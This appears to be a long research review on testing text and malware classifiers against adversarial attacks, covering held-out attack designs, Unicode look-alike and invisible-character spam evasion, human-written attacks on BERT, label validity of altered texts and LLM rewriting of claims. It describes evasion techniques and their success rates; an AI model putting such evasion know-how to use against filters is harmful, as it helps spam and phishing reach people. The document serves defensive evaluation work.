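A good result is hard to interpret when a detector is tested only on the attacks used to train it. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained detectors of malicious network traffic on records altered by eight attacks, then tested them on other records altered by the same eight. The best detector, an ensemble of decision trees, let 3% of the altered records pass as normal, compared with an average of 25% for single models with the same training. But a separate classifier identified which of the eight attacks had altered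 a record with 97% accuracy. Each attack evidently leaves its own traces, so the detector may have learned to recognise those and could miss a ninth attack that leaves different ones. Alatawi therefore limits the claim of robustness to the attacks tested.

### Spam messages and seven unfamiliar alterations

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* applies the held-out design to a small version of BERT with 28.8 million parameters. The researchers altered spam messages in nine ways. Six are visible: putting a space inside a word, inserting, deleting or swapping letters, using similar symbols such as "0" for "o", and replacing a word with a near neighbour. The other three are hard to see: adding invisible characters, substituting Unicode look-alikes, and adding control characters that make text appear on screen in a different order from the one stored. The visible alterations changed only words from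 a list of 500 common spam keywords and left links and phone numbers intact, because spammers need those to work.

For the partly hardened model, the researchers took a tenth of the spam in the training set, altered it with inserted letters and invisible characters, and added the results to the training data. They held out the other seven types. The fully hardened model trained on all nine. Since the test messages were all spam, the figures are the shares of spam that each model caught:

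| Alteration | Regular BERT | Partly hardened | Fully hardened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| Inserted letters (in training) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (in training) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
| Similar symbols | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
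| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

The partly hardened model's clear failure is on look-alike letters. Out of 100 spam messages that contain them, about 20 get past it, compared with about 59 for the regular model and fewer than one for the fully hardened model. The researchers conclude that protection carries over almost completely to attacks in the same family but much less well to those in a different one. Their explanation is that look-alikes are the only held-out alteration that introduces letters from another alphabet, and that training on inserted Latin letters or invisible characters does not prepare a model for them.

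Spammers could use look-alike characters in practice. When the researchers sent ten messages of each type between real phones, the look-alikes and invisible characters arrived intact, but the reordered text did not. Three messaging apps with spam filters caught 78.5% to 89.6% of the unaltered spam, but only 40.4% to 42.7% of the spam with look-alikes.

The conclusion about attack families depends on how one groups the attacks. The researchers put replaced words in the same class as inserted letters, although one changes words and the other changes characters. They put look-alike and invisible characters in different classes, although both change the Unicode characters and the paper elsewhere groups them together as imperceptible attacks. If those two were in the same family, the largest gap in the table would be within a family.

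The share of the benefit that carried over also shows a less clear pattern than the gap does. Training on inserted letters and invisible characters delivered two-thirds of the possible improvement against look-alikes and reordering, but only half against added spaces, which the researchers count as a similar edit. The partly hardened model therefore learned something useful about look-alikes, but it still missed a fifth of them because the regular model had performed so poorly on them.

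The 99.5% for full training may also overstate the detector's performance. The researchers took their look-alikes from published attack code and describe no separate set for testing. If the same substitutions appear in training and testing, the test resembles one of a synonym defence where attacker and defender use the same list. A spammer who used letters from a different alphabet might evade the detector more often.

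### Fixed alterations and what the model may have learned

The small gaps would be stronger evidence if the visible edits had done more damage. Regular BERT caught at least 94.1% of the visibly altered spam, so training could add at most 5.9 percentage points. By contrast, a single edit chosen by Charmer's search fooled a regular BERT on 64% of film-review sentences, though that was a different task.

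The spam researchers describe their attacks as searches with a goal, but their results look like those of fixed alterations, prepared once and given to every model. The fully hardened model caught 97.9% of the unaltered spam and 99.7% of the spam with inserted letters, while one publicly available model improved from 78.3% to 89.0%. Detection would not rise if the attacker searched against each model, because the attacker could always send the original message. The figures therefore measure resistance to ready-made alterations, and a query-only attacker who chose which letters to change would probably get more spam through. The difference can be large, as Yoo and Qi's model resisted nearly all of a set of old adversarial examples but only a third of direct attacks.

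The training data could also have inflated the models' scores. The researchers altered only the spam, so nearly every garbled message in training was spam. A model can learn from this to treat strange characters as a sign of spam, whatever the message is about. That would explain why the fully hardened model caught more spam after eight of the nine alterations than it did when the spam was unaltered. It might also explain why training on inserted and invisible characters helped against look-alike characters, since all three can break familiar words into unusual tokens.

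This is not necessarily a fault in a spam filter, because few honest senders mix Latin and Cyrillic letters within a word. But many make typing errors, and the paper reports no test on altered legitimate messages. Full adversarial training raised the share of ordinary legitimate messages wrongly flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%.

The comparison also mixes variety with quantity, because the fully hardened model trained on more types of alteration and probably on several times as many altered messages. Giving both models the same number of altered messages would have separated the two. The researchers say in one passage that they took the altered messages from the test set, but in a later one that they took them from the training set. If the earlier passage is right, the fully hardened model may have trained on versions of some test messages. That would affect about 30 of 300 on average, too few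 to account for a gap of 19.8 points.

### Sampling error and the number of messages

The paper gives the size of the test as 300 spam messages. If a model catches a share $p$ of $n$ messages, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 79.7% of 300 messages, this is 4.6 points either way. The margin is smaller for percentages close to 100, so it would be a mistake to apply 4.6 points to the whole table. A gap also involves two percentages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both contribute to its margin:

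$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The calculation depends on $n$, and the reported figures do not all fit 300. Catching 298 messages out of 300 gives 99.3% and catching 299 gives 99.7%, so 99.5% is impossible. It does fit 390 out of 392, as do most of the results that the paper gives to two decimals. But 79.7% fits 300 and not 392, and 94.2% fits neither. The researchers may have used different numbers of messages in different tests. These are the margins for both sizes:

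| Held-out alteration | Gap | Margin with 300 messages | Margin with 392 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Reordering | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 19.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Chance could explain the gaps of 0.3 points or less, and the gap for added spaces is borderline. The gap for reordering is probably real, although spammers cannot use that alteration in a text message. The gap for look-alikes is far too large to be due to chance with either number of messages.

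These margins are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Both models were tested on the same messages, so comparing their results message by message would probably be more precise. But the margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test messages. The paper reports one random seed for BERT, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

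### Detectors with different tokenisers

The paper's defence against unforeseen attacks exploits the uneven transfer of attacks between text models with different tokenisers. The researchers combined the partly hardened BERT, which reads word pieces, with an LSTM that reads whole words and with fastText, a simple classifier that they list as using fragments of words. The ensemble flags a message if any of its three members does, which they call the minority rule.

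The ensemble caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alikes, compared with 79.7% for the partly hardened BERT alone. (The paper's text gives 91.42% in one place, but its results table gives 88.6%.) The ensemble also caught 96.7% of the reordered spam and at least 97.2% of the spam with every other alteration.

Different tokenisers evidently help, but the detectors still make many of the same mistakes. On their own, the partly hardened BERT missed 20.3% of the messages with look-alikes, the LSTM 27.6% and fastText 66.6%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same message in

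$$0.203\times0.276\times0.666\approx3.7\%$$

of cases. The ensemble in fact missed 11.4%, about three times as many.

The LSTM caught 72.2% of the spam with invisible characters, 72.4% with look-alikes and 72.2% after reordering. Its tokeniser has a vocabulary of 14,000 words and replaces all others with the same "unknown" marker, so the three alterations may produce almost identical input. The LSTM may therefore contribute by flagging messages because they are unreadable, without recognising any spam in them.

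The minority rule also lets any one member cause a false alarm. The ensemble wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the fully hardened BERT. Nearly all of the ensemble's false alarms came from the LSTM, which wrongly flagged 2.90% on its own.

A two-point difference in the share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged matters when spam is rare. If 500 of 10,000 messages were spam, then at the measured rates the fully hardened BERT would flag 493 spam messages and 78 legitimate ones. The ensemble would flag 497 spam messages and 279 legitimate ones, so more than a third of the messages it blocked would be legitimate. Adding more detectors makes false alarms more common. A version with seven detectors, none adversarially trained, wrongly flagged 11.36% of legitimate messages and caught only 85.0% of the spam with look-alikes.

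A stricter voting rule reduces false alarms but misses most of the spam with look-alikes. The ensemble caught 48.6% of it when two of the three detectors had to agree, and 20.6% when all three did. The researchers recommend these rules for channels that carry bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message does most harm. Operators who follow that advice should not count on the robustness measured under the minority rule. Alatawi also found that combining ordinary detectors did not reliably help. A majority vote among nine detectors let 60% of the altered network records through, and some of the nine did better alone.

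For look-alikes, it is simpler to include them in training, since the fully hardened BERT caught more of them with fewer false alarms. The ensemble is useful mainly against attacks that developers cannot train on because nobody has thought of them yet. However, the alterations in these tests were chosen without using the ensemble's answers. An attacker who queried the ensemble would have to fool all three detectors with one message, which should be harder than fooling one, but the paper does not test how much harder.

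### Two attacks on a malware detector

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested whether training a malware detector against one type of attack protects it against another, in both directions. One of the two attacks is a search that queries the detector. The detector converts each Windows program file into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18, and its developers update it every month because malware changes quickly. Because the study used program files, its results do not show how text classifiers behave.

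One attack used PGD to alter the pixels of the image, and the result need not correspond to any program that runs. The other, MalGuise, alters the file itself by adding instructions that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. It queries the detector for its score and uses a tree search to decide where to add them.

Li and colleagues trained six versions of the detector on PGD and two on files altered by MalGuise. They attacked only malware that all the versions, including the undefended one, had caught beforehand. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine versions, averaged over five months and three alarm thresholds, and the share of malware caught without an attack:

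| Training | Success of PGD (changes up to 8/255) | Success of MalGuise | Malware caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, changes up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, changes up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, which succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of the malware against the six PGD-trained versions, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These differences were smaller than the variation in monthly results.

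The failure against PGD is less surprising, because PGD has full access to the detector and may change every pixel, while MalGuise can make only changes that keep the program working. An operator who faces only query-only attackers may not need to resist PGD. The failure of PGD training against MalGuise is more relevant, because a defence built on gradients brought no consistent benefit against an attack that someone could carry out with real files. PGD training resembles training a text classifier on shifted embeddings, which also correspond to nothing an attacker could send.

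The evidence for that failure is limited because MalGuise had so little effect to begin with. Li and colleagues checked their copy of the attack against another detector, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that their own detector mostly ignores small local changes, which gives the search only a weak signal to follow. If so, the 12.9% could partly reflect false robustness. They allowed 40 attempts at each of six stages and considered a much larger search impractical. They did not report testing files altered to fool a different detector, a test that would not have depended on that signal.

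A held-out attack can also be a stronger form of a familiar one, as the PGD results show. Against the version trained on changes of up to 2/255, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time when held to that limit and 75.9% of the time when allowed changes four times as large. Developers who hold out whole attack types should therefore also hold out stronger forms of the familiar ones.

### Attacks written by people

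All these attacks follow fixed rules, but people trying to deceive a classifier can rewrite a text completely and learn from one another's successes. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on automatic attacks prepares a model for human attackers.

Their main dataset was ANLI, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators collected the statements in rounds. Crowdworkers wrote statements that fooled a model, the creators trained a stronger model partly on those statements, and crowdworkers attacked again. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on ordinary examples and the human attacks from round 1, holding out rounds 2 and 3. They then added synthetic examples made from round 1 by different methods:

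| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 (held out) | Round 3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation with label control | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training against TextFooler or BERT-Attack did not reliably prepare the model for human attacks. It lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 and raised it by at most two points on round 3. Even the best of these held-out results is no better than chance, which is about 33% with three possible answers.

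Sinha and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating model, on the human attacks so that it would imitate them directly. Given a passage and an intended label, it learned to write a statement like those the crowdworkers had written. The other version added a small classifier that steered each new word towards the intended label. It often recombined phrases from existing attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

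The better of the two imitation methods raised accuracy by about 11 points on each held-out round. The generator was no better at the task than the classifier, so the gain cannot be explained simply by training on a stronger model's output. But the classifier still got most of the human attacks wrong.

The results for hate speech were weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the round of attacks that the generator had imitated, direct imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, the 8% improvement that the paper reports. On the two later rounds, direct imitation slightly lowered AUC. The version with label control raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but these gains were about as large as their standard errors.

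Wrong labels alone do not explain TextFooler's failure. When the researchers checked 100 of its ANLI examples, only 51 had the correct label, but direct imitation still helped with just 39 correct. The version with label control had 78. A high attack success rate did not predict useful training data either. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the original model 96% of the time, compared with 76% for direct imitation. Developers often use this rate to decide whether to train on an attack.

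No human attackers tried to fool the retrained models. Rounds 2 and 3 were fixed sets of examples that crowdworkers had written to fool other models, so the test shares a weakness with the spam study. Attackers who could query the new model might find what the imitation had missed. Human attackers did not target the models in the 2026 studies of spam, malware and network traffic either.

The method also needs many human attacks to learn from. Direct imitation raised accuracy on round 2 from 32.5% to 36.5% when it had about 1,000, but with only 100 or 200, accuracy fell below the level without synthetic examples. Training on imitated attacks also lowered accuracy on ordinary examples. Sinha and colleagues warn that this training may also weaken a model against other kinds of attack, such as TextFooler's.

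## Whether the altered text still means the same

Sinha and colleagues found that the original label no longer fit about half of the TextFooler examples they checked. A model that changes its answer on such a text may well be right, but the test counts the change as an error. If many successful attacks are like this, published accuracy under attack understates how robust the models are.

Researchers who attack images seldom have to worry about whether the altered input still means the same. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that unless the true label has to stay the same, attacking a sentiment classifier is trivial, because the attacker can replace "amazing" with "awful".

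Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, distinguish two requirements for altered text. It is valid if people still give it the original label, and natural if it seems to have been written by a person. Whether the model has made an error depends only on validity. A positive review altered to include odd phrases is still an adversarial example if people read it as positive but the model labels it negative.

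### What the automatic checks measure

An attack may try thousands of candidates for one text, too many for people to read, so attack tools rely on automatic checks. The most common check uses a sentence encoder to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, and rejects the candidate if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. Other checks limit the share of words changed, the edit distance or the number of new errors a grammar checker finds.

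Take an invented review of 20 words: "I would recommend this small hotel near the station to anyone who wants quiet rooms, good food and friendly staff." Suppose that a very simple encoder adds up the vectors of the words. Each vector has length 1, and the vectors of different words are at right angles, except that every replacement has a cosine of $c$ with the word it replaces. If the attacker replaces $k$ of the $n$ words, the similarity of the two texts is

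$$1-\frac{k\,(1-c)}{n}$$

With $c=0.5$, two possible alterations score as follows:

| Alteration | Words changed | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wouldn't" in place of "would" | 5% | 0.975 | Reversed |
| "suggest", "little", "by", "anybody", "peaceful", "nice" and "kind" in place of the original words | 35% | 0.825 | Much the same |

A threshold of 0.84, as used in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, would accept the reversed review and reject the harmless rewording. A 30% limit on changed words would do the same. A grammar checker would find no errors in either text.

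Real encoders take context into account, but their scores can also be too high or too low. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared altered AG News items with the originals, and BAE had the highest average similarity of all the attacks, at 0.97. Yet when Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people short reviews altered by BAE, the participants gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. On AG News, DeepWordBug's misspellings scored 0.78, lower than the 0.84 for TextFooler's synonyms, although people can usually read a misspelled word.

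Word overlap is no more reliable as a test of whether meaning is preserved. Xu and colleagues limited HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients, to changing one word per Yelp review. The altered reviews scored 92.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap, but crowdworkers found that only 44% kept their original sentiment, compared with 86% of unaltered reviews. Xu and colleagues also tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English, and it rated a jumble of words as very acceptable.

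### How people read the altered texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of the human evaluations. They applied nine word-substitution attacks to ordinary sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and 378 people judged the altered texts, which were up to 50 words long. Participants gave 71.9% of these texts the same label as the dataset.

The paper concludes that people would put 28.1% of adversarial examples into a different class. That overstates the damage, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11.2% of the unaltered texts. If people misread altered texts equally often, and a share $r$ of these texts has truly reversed its sentiment, the expected agreement is

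$$A=(1-r)(1-e)+r\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1-e-A}{1-2e}$$

where $e$ is the error rate of 11.2%. This gives $r\approx 22\%$ for all nine attacks together, but the attacks differ greatly:

| Attack | Texts given the original label | Estimated share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% |
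| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |

The estimates assume that a text either keeps its sentiment or reverses it. But many texts may have lost any clear sentiment, and the questionnaire had no "cannot tell" option. If people guessed on those, 86% of BAE's texts would have to be unclear. In either case, a classifier that changed its answer on one of BAE's texts was often not making a clear mistake.

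The ranking is consistent with where each attack gets its replacement words. BAE and CLARE both use a language model, which may produce "dull" as a replacement for "charming", while TextFooler uses word vectors that keep antonyms apart. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between TextFooler's texts and the originals.

Xu and colleagues found TextFooler less faithful. Crowdworkers judged that 69% of the short Yelp reviews it altered kept their sentiment, 21% reversed it and 10% were unclear. The researchers conclude that the attacks they tested "cheat" by flipping the sentiment. But the 69% figure comes from only 50 reviews and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the larger study is the better guide for sentiment.

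TextGrad, the white-box attack used in the character-edit experiments, reportedly does even more damage to meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding by its developers that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. *TextGrad* (2022) also reports that, of all the attacks on BERT for SST-2, this one produced the most predictable text, as measured by a language model, so fluent wording isn't evidence that the meaning has survived. However, a change of meaning doesn't always change the label. For example, a positive review is still positive if the attacker swaps one actor's role for another's.

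Invalid examples can also harm adversarial training. If an altered review is now negative but keeps its old positive label, training on it teaches the model to call negative reviews positive. This may be one reason why TextGrad training lowers BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences so much, though *TextGrad* does not test this explanation. In tests by TextGrad's developers, training on TextFooler lowered that accuracy by less than half as much.

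### Checking labels with other models

*DecisionRobust*, a benchmark from October 2026, applies a validity check to recent decision models. These models receive a question and its possible answers with each request and return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one such model, Jev, to guide eight text-editing attacks, then gave the same altered texts to five other models.

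For the check, two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each altered question without seeing the correct answer. An altered text passed only if both gave that answer. The table shows how often at least one attack fooled each model, from a set of 50 SST-2 sentences, leaving out those the model had misclassified before the attack:

| Model | All successes | Successes that passed the check | Share that passed |
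|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacks built on it) | 93.9% | 73.5% | 78% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 50% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% | 32% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% | 48% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% | 47% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% | 26% |

The check removed about a fifth of the successes against Jev but two-thirds of those against AutoTrust. A likely reason is that reversing a sentence's meaning changes any competent model's answer, while a typo chosen to exploit Jev's weaknesses often fools only Jev. If so, a larger share of the texts that transfer would be invalid. Anyone who tests a text classifier with transferred examples should therefore check the labels especially carefully.

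The checked figures may be too low. If an altered text fools one of the two checking models, the check rejects it even if every human reader would keep the original label. Lan and colleagues also applied the check only after the attacks had finished. Had they applied it during the attacks, the search could have continued after a rejection and perhaps found a valid text.

These drops come from the label check alone. Lan and colleagues later did a separate review of meaning on a smaller selection of texts that had fooled several models. GPT-5 compared each original with its altered version without seeing the correct answer or any model's prediction. People then made the final decision on every text. They rejected changes to facts, names, quantities or intent even where the label stayed the same, but allowed spelling errors that a reader could correct.

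The final set had 141 altered texts, and all 30 models tested were less accurate on them than on the originals. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's decision service fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. The texts had been chosen partly because they fooled several models, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on ordinary text. They show that models still make errors on altered texts after those texts have been carefully reviewed.

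Lan and colleagues do not describe any of the models as adversarially trained. Their results show how much of a measured loss can disappear when someone checks the labels, but not whether adversarial training reduces the loss that remains.

### Unnatural text and anomaly detection

A related objection is that most texts that fool models like BERT are unnatural and unlikely to occur in practice. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*. To support it, they trained anomaly detectors, which are classifiers that separate original texts from altered ones.

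They trained a detector for each attack and dataset in two stages. In the first, it learned from texts with the kind of edits the attack makes, whether or not they fooled a model. In the second, it learned from the attack's adversarial examples. They then ran the attacks again, accepting only texts that the detector rated as more likely original than altered. These are the success rates against an ordinary BERT, without and with the detector:

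| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.3% → 2.8% | 74.2% → 23.2% |
| TextFooler | 61.0% → 31.4% | 86.6% → 40.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 87.2% → 11.5% | 87.5% → 18.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such models are less fragile than earlier work claimed. But the detector measures how recognisable an attack's edits are, not whether the label has changed. On SST-2 it worked best against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings people can usually read. BERT still misclassified most of those texts, even though they were easy to detect.

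Their own defence supports this reading. When the detector flagged a text, they reworded it in several ways, such as by translating it into another language and back, and averaged BERT's predictions across the versions. On SST-2, this raised accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack from 19.7% to 62.3%, without reducing accuracy on unaltered sentences. Rewording could hardly have recovered so many correct labels if the misspellings had destroyed the meaning.

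So the detector is more useful as a defence than as evidence that BERT was already robust. But the SST-2 detector for TextFooler wrongly flagged 18.9% of unaltered texts. Each detector was also trained on the attack it was meant to catch, so an unfamiliar attack might get past it.

### Typos, look-alikes and clumsy text

The usual reply to the objection about meaning is that it applies mainly to word substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that character edits preserve meaning much better. In one example from *DecisionRobust*, an attack changed "god awful" to "god aiful" in a film review. Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%, although few readers would misunderstand the review.

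The results by attack support the reply for sentiment, but not for every task. The table gives success rates against Jev before and after the label check. SememePSO is the particle-swarm attack called PSO above, and MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects:

| Attack | Kind of edit | SST-2 | SMS spam | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 22.4% → 18.4% | 14.4% → 3.1% | 52.9% → 11.8% |
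| Charmer | Characters | 94.9% → 59.2% | 83.5% → 50.5% | 95.1% → 28.4% |
| TextFooler | Words | 30.6% → 12.2% | 11.3% → 2.1% | 83.8% → 6.9% |
| SememePSO | Words | 64.3% → 13.3% | 23.7% → 8.2% | 92.2% → 19.1% |

On SST-2, most successful character edits passed the check, but most successful word substitutions failed it. On MMLU, most of both kinds failed. This may be because an exam question can depend on a single term or number, and one wrong character can turn it into a different one. The misspelled questions may also have been too hard for the two checking models, or the models might have answered some of the original questions wrongly too. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

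Look-alike characters are the clearest exception to the objection. A reader sees the same message and has no reason to change the label, so nearly all of the loss these characters caused in the spam study was real.

Another reply is that attackers may not mind clumsy text. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, but they also suspected 21.4% of the originals. The questionnaire had told them to expect altered texts, so ordinary readers would probably notice less. Participants suspected 73.0% of the adversarial texts that they thought grammatical, but only 44.6% of those in which they saw errors, perhaps because people make errors too.

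How clumsy an attacker's text can be depends on its purpose. A phishing email has to convince its reader, while a badly written advert for pills can still sell some. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that human judgement matters less where no person reads the text. But this excuses only unnatural wording and not a change in meaning, since an attacker gains nothing by getting an insult past a filter if it no longer reads as an insult.

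### Rewriting by language models

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences, which should produce more natural text than swapping words one at a time. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on systems that look up evidence and judge whether a political claim is true. Their attack used language models to rewrite each claim, with access only to the system's final verdict. With at most ten queries per claim, it succeeded on roughly a fifth to two-fifths of claims against three modern systems.

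Every rewrite had to pass four checks. Two measured its similarity to the original, with thresholds based on three people's ratings of 200 pairs of claims. A language model then checked whether the central assertion was unchanged, and another checked whether the text was coherent. This is more thorough than a single similarity threshold, but GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and checked their meaning. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result and that no person evaluated the successful rewrites.

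Human evaluation matters because the successful rewrites used more hedging words, such as "reportedly" and "might". "The mayor reportedly cut the budget" can be true when "The mayor cut the budget" is false, so a system that changes its verdict could be right. Bethany and colleagues regard the changes as stylistic. Their defence, which simplified each claim and removed ambiguous qualifiers, reduced the attack's success by 48% to 65% on the three systems. That reduction would be expected whether the hedges had made the systems misjudge claims whose meaning was unchanged or had changed what the claims meant.

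Two attacks in *DecisionRobust* also used a language model to rewrite texts. On SST-2, they fooled Jev in only 8.2% and 4.1% of cases, but three-quarters of these successes passed the label check. SCPN, an older paraphrasing method, fooled it in 12.2% of cases, but its success rate fell to 1.0% after the check. Each attack had at most 12 successes, but the results suggest that a language model can rewrite texts and preserve their labels well when the search is restricted.

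Neither study describes its target models as adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether training on word substitutions or character edits helps against rewriting.

### The losses that shrink most

The estimated shares of reversed texts give a rough idea of how far published results might change. Take Yoo and Qi's results for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, before and after A2T training. If the attacks reversed as many texts there as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which used the same collection among others, removing those texts gives:

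| Attack | Published success, before and after hardening | Success without reversed texts |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.6% → 90.6% | 88% → 87% |
| PWWS | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67% → 66% |
| PSO | 81.6% → 73.2% | 55% → 49% |
| BAE | 52.6% → 51.5% | 30% → 29% |

The objection therefore casts most doubt on the losses under BAE and PSO, and probably on those under CLARE and TextGrad too. It hardly affects TextFooler's results on sentiment. But for tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, even TextFooler's results are doubtful, since replacing one word with a near-synonym can break the inference. Its 92.2% success rate on SNLI after hardening is therefore less trustworthy than its 90.6% on Rotten Tomatoes.

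The table also shows that Yoo and Qi's comparison between the regular and the hardened model holds when the same share of texts is removed from both. A2T training still has almost no benefit against TextFooler, PWWS or BAE on this dataset. But the shares may differ. If a hardened model resists more of the valid alterations, reversed texts will make up more of its remaining errors, much as they seem to for AutoTrust in *DecisionRobust*. The training would then have helped more than the published figures suggest. The human evaluations by Dyrmishi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues can't show whether the shares differ, because they used texts built to fool ordinary models.

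## How to test a text defence beyond the attack it was trained on

Even when people check every label, a test covers only the attacks in it. Many of the defences described so far did well under the attack their developers had in mind and much worse under another. A test that goes further has five steps:

1. State what the attacker sees and may change. An attacker on a spam filter, for instance, might see the probability of "spam" and be free to alter anything except links and phone numbers.
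2. Choose attacks from several families, and keep at least one out of training. If the developer adjusts the defence after seeing the result for that attack, it no longer counts as held out.
3. Fix the query budget in advance, and use the same one for every model in the comparison.
4. Attack the defended model itself, with any spelling corrector, detector or vote switched on. Texts that fooled another model are a useful addition but no substitute.
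5. Report the accuracy under each attack and under all of them together, with margins of error, counting only altered texts that keep their label.

### The threat model

The first step is to define the threat model, because success rates mean little without it. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that papers count an attack as successful under different conditions. The model must usually give a wrong label, but only some papers also require the attacker to stay within a query budget or a maximum size of change. On the same image network, the Square attack had a success rate of 92.2% and the ZO-ADMM attack had 100%. However, Square had to keep its changes below a fixed size, while ZO-ADMM's figure includes every image that got a wrong label, however large the change. Mahmood and Rathbun's own comparison lists no query budget for Square, although *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues,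 2019) allowed it 10,000 queries per image.

No single number describes how far a text has moved from the original, so a text defence needs a longer statement of what the attacker may do and know. The tester should give the share of words and the number of characters that may change, the characters the attacker may type, the minimum similarity to the original, and whether the attacker knows the defender's synonym list. Small details can decide the result, as the restriction to lower-case letters did in the tests of typo correctors.

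### Accuracy under all attacks together

Suppose that a model classifies ten texts correctly and a tester runs three attacks on each. A tick means that the model still gives the correct label after the attack:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| B | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 60% |
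| C | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| All three | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 10% |

The model gets at least half of the texts right against each attack separately. But an attacker who can use all three needs only one of them to work, and text 5 is the only text the model gets right against all three.

Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies text $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Then for $n$ texts

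$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,c_a(x_i)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(x_i)$$

Combined accuracy uses the most damaging attack for each text, while the lowest separate accuracy uses the single attack that does the most damage overall. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends reporting combined accuracy for image classifiers. Readers cannot work it out from the separate accuracies, since 50%, 60% and 60% are compatible with any combined accuracy from 0% to 50%.

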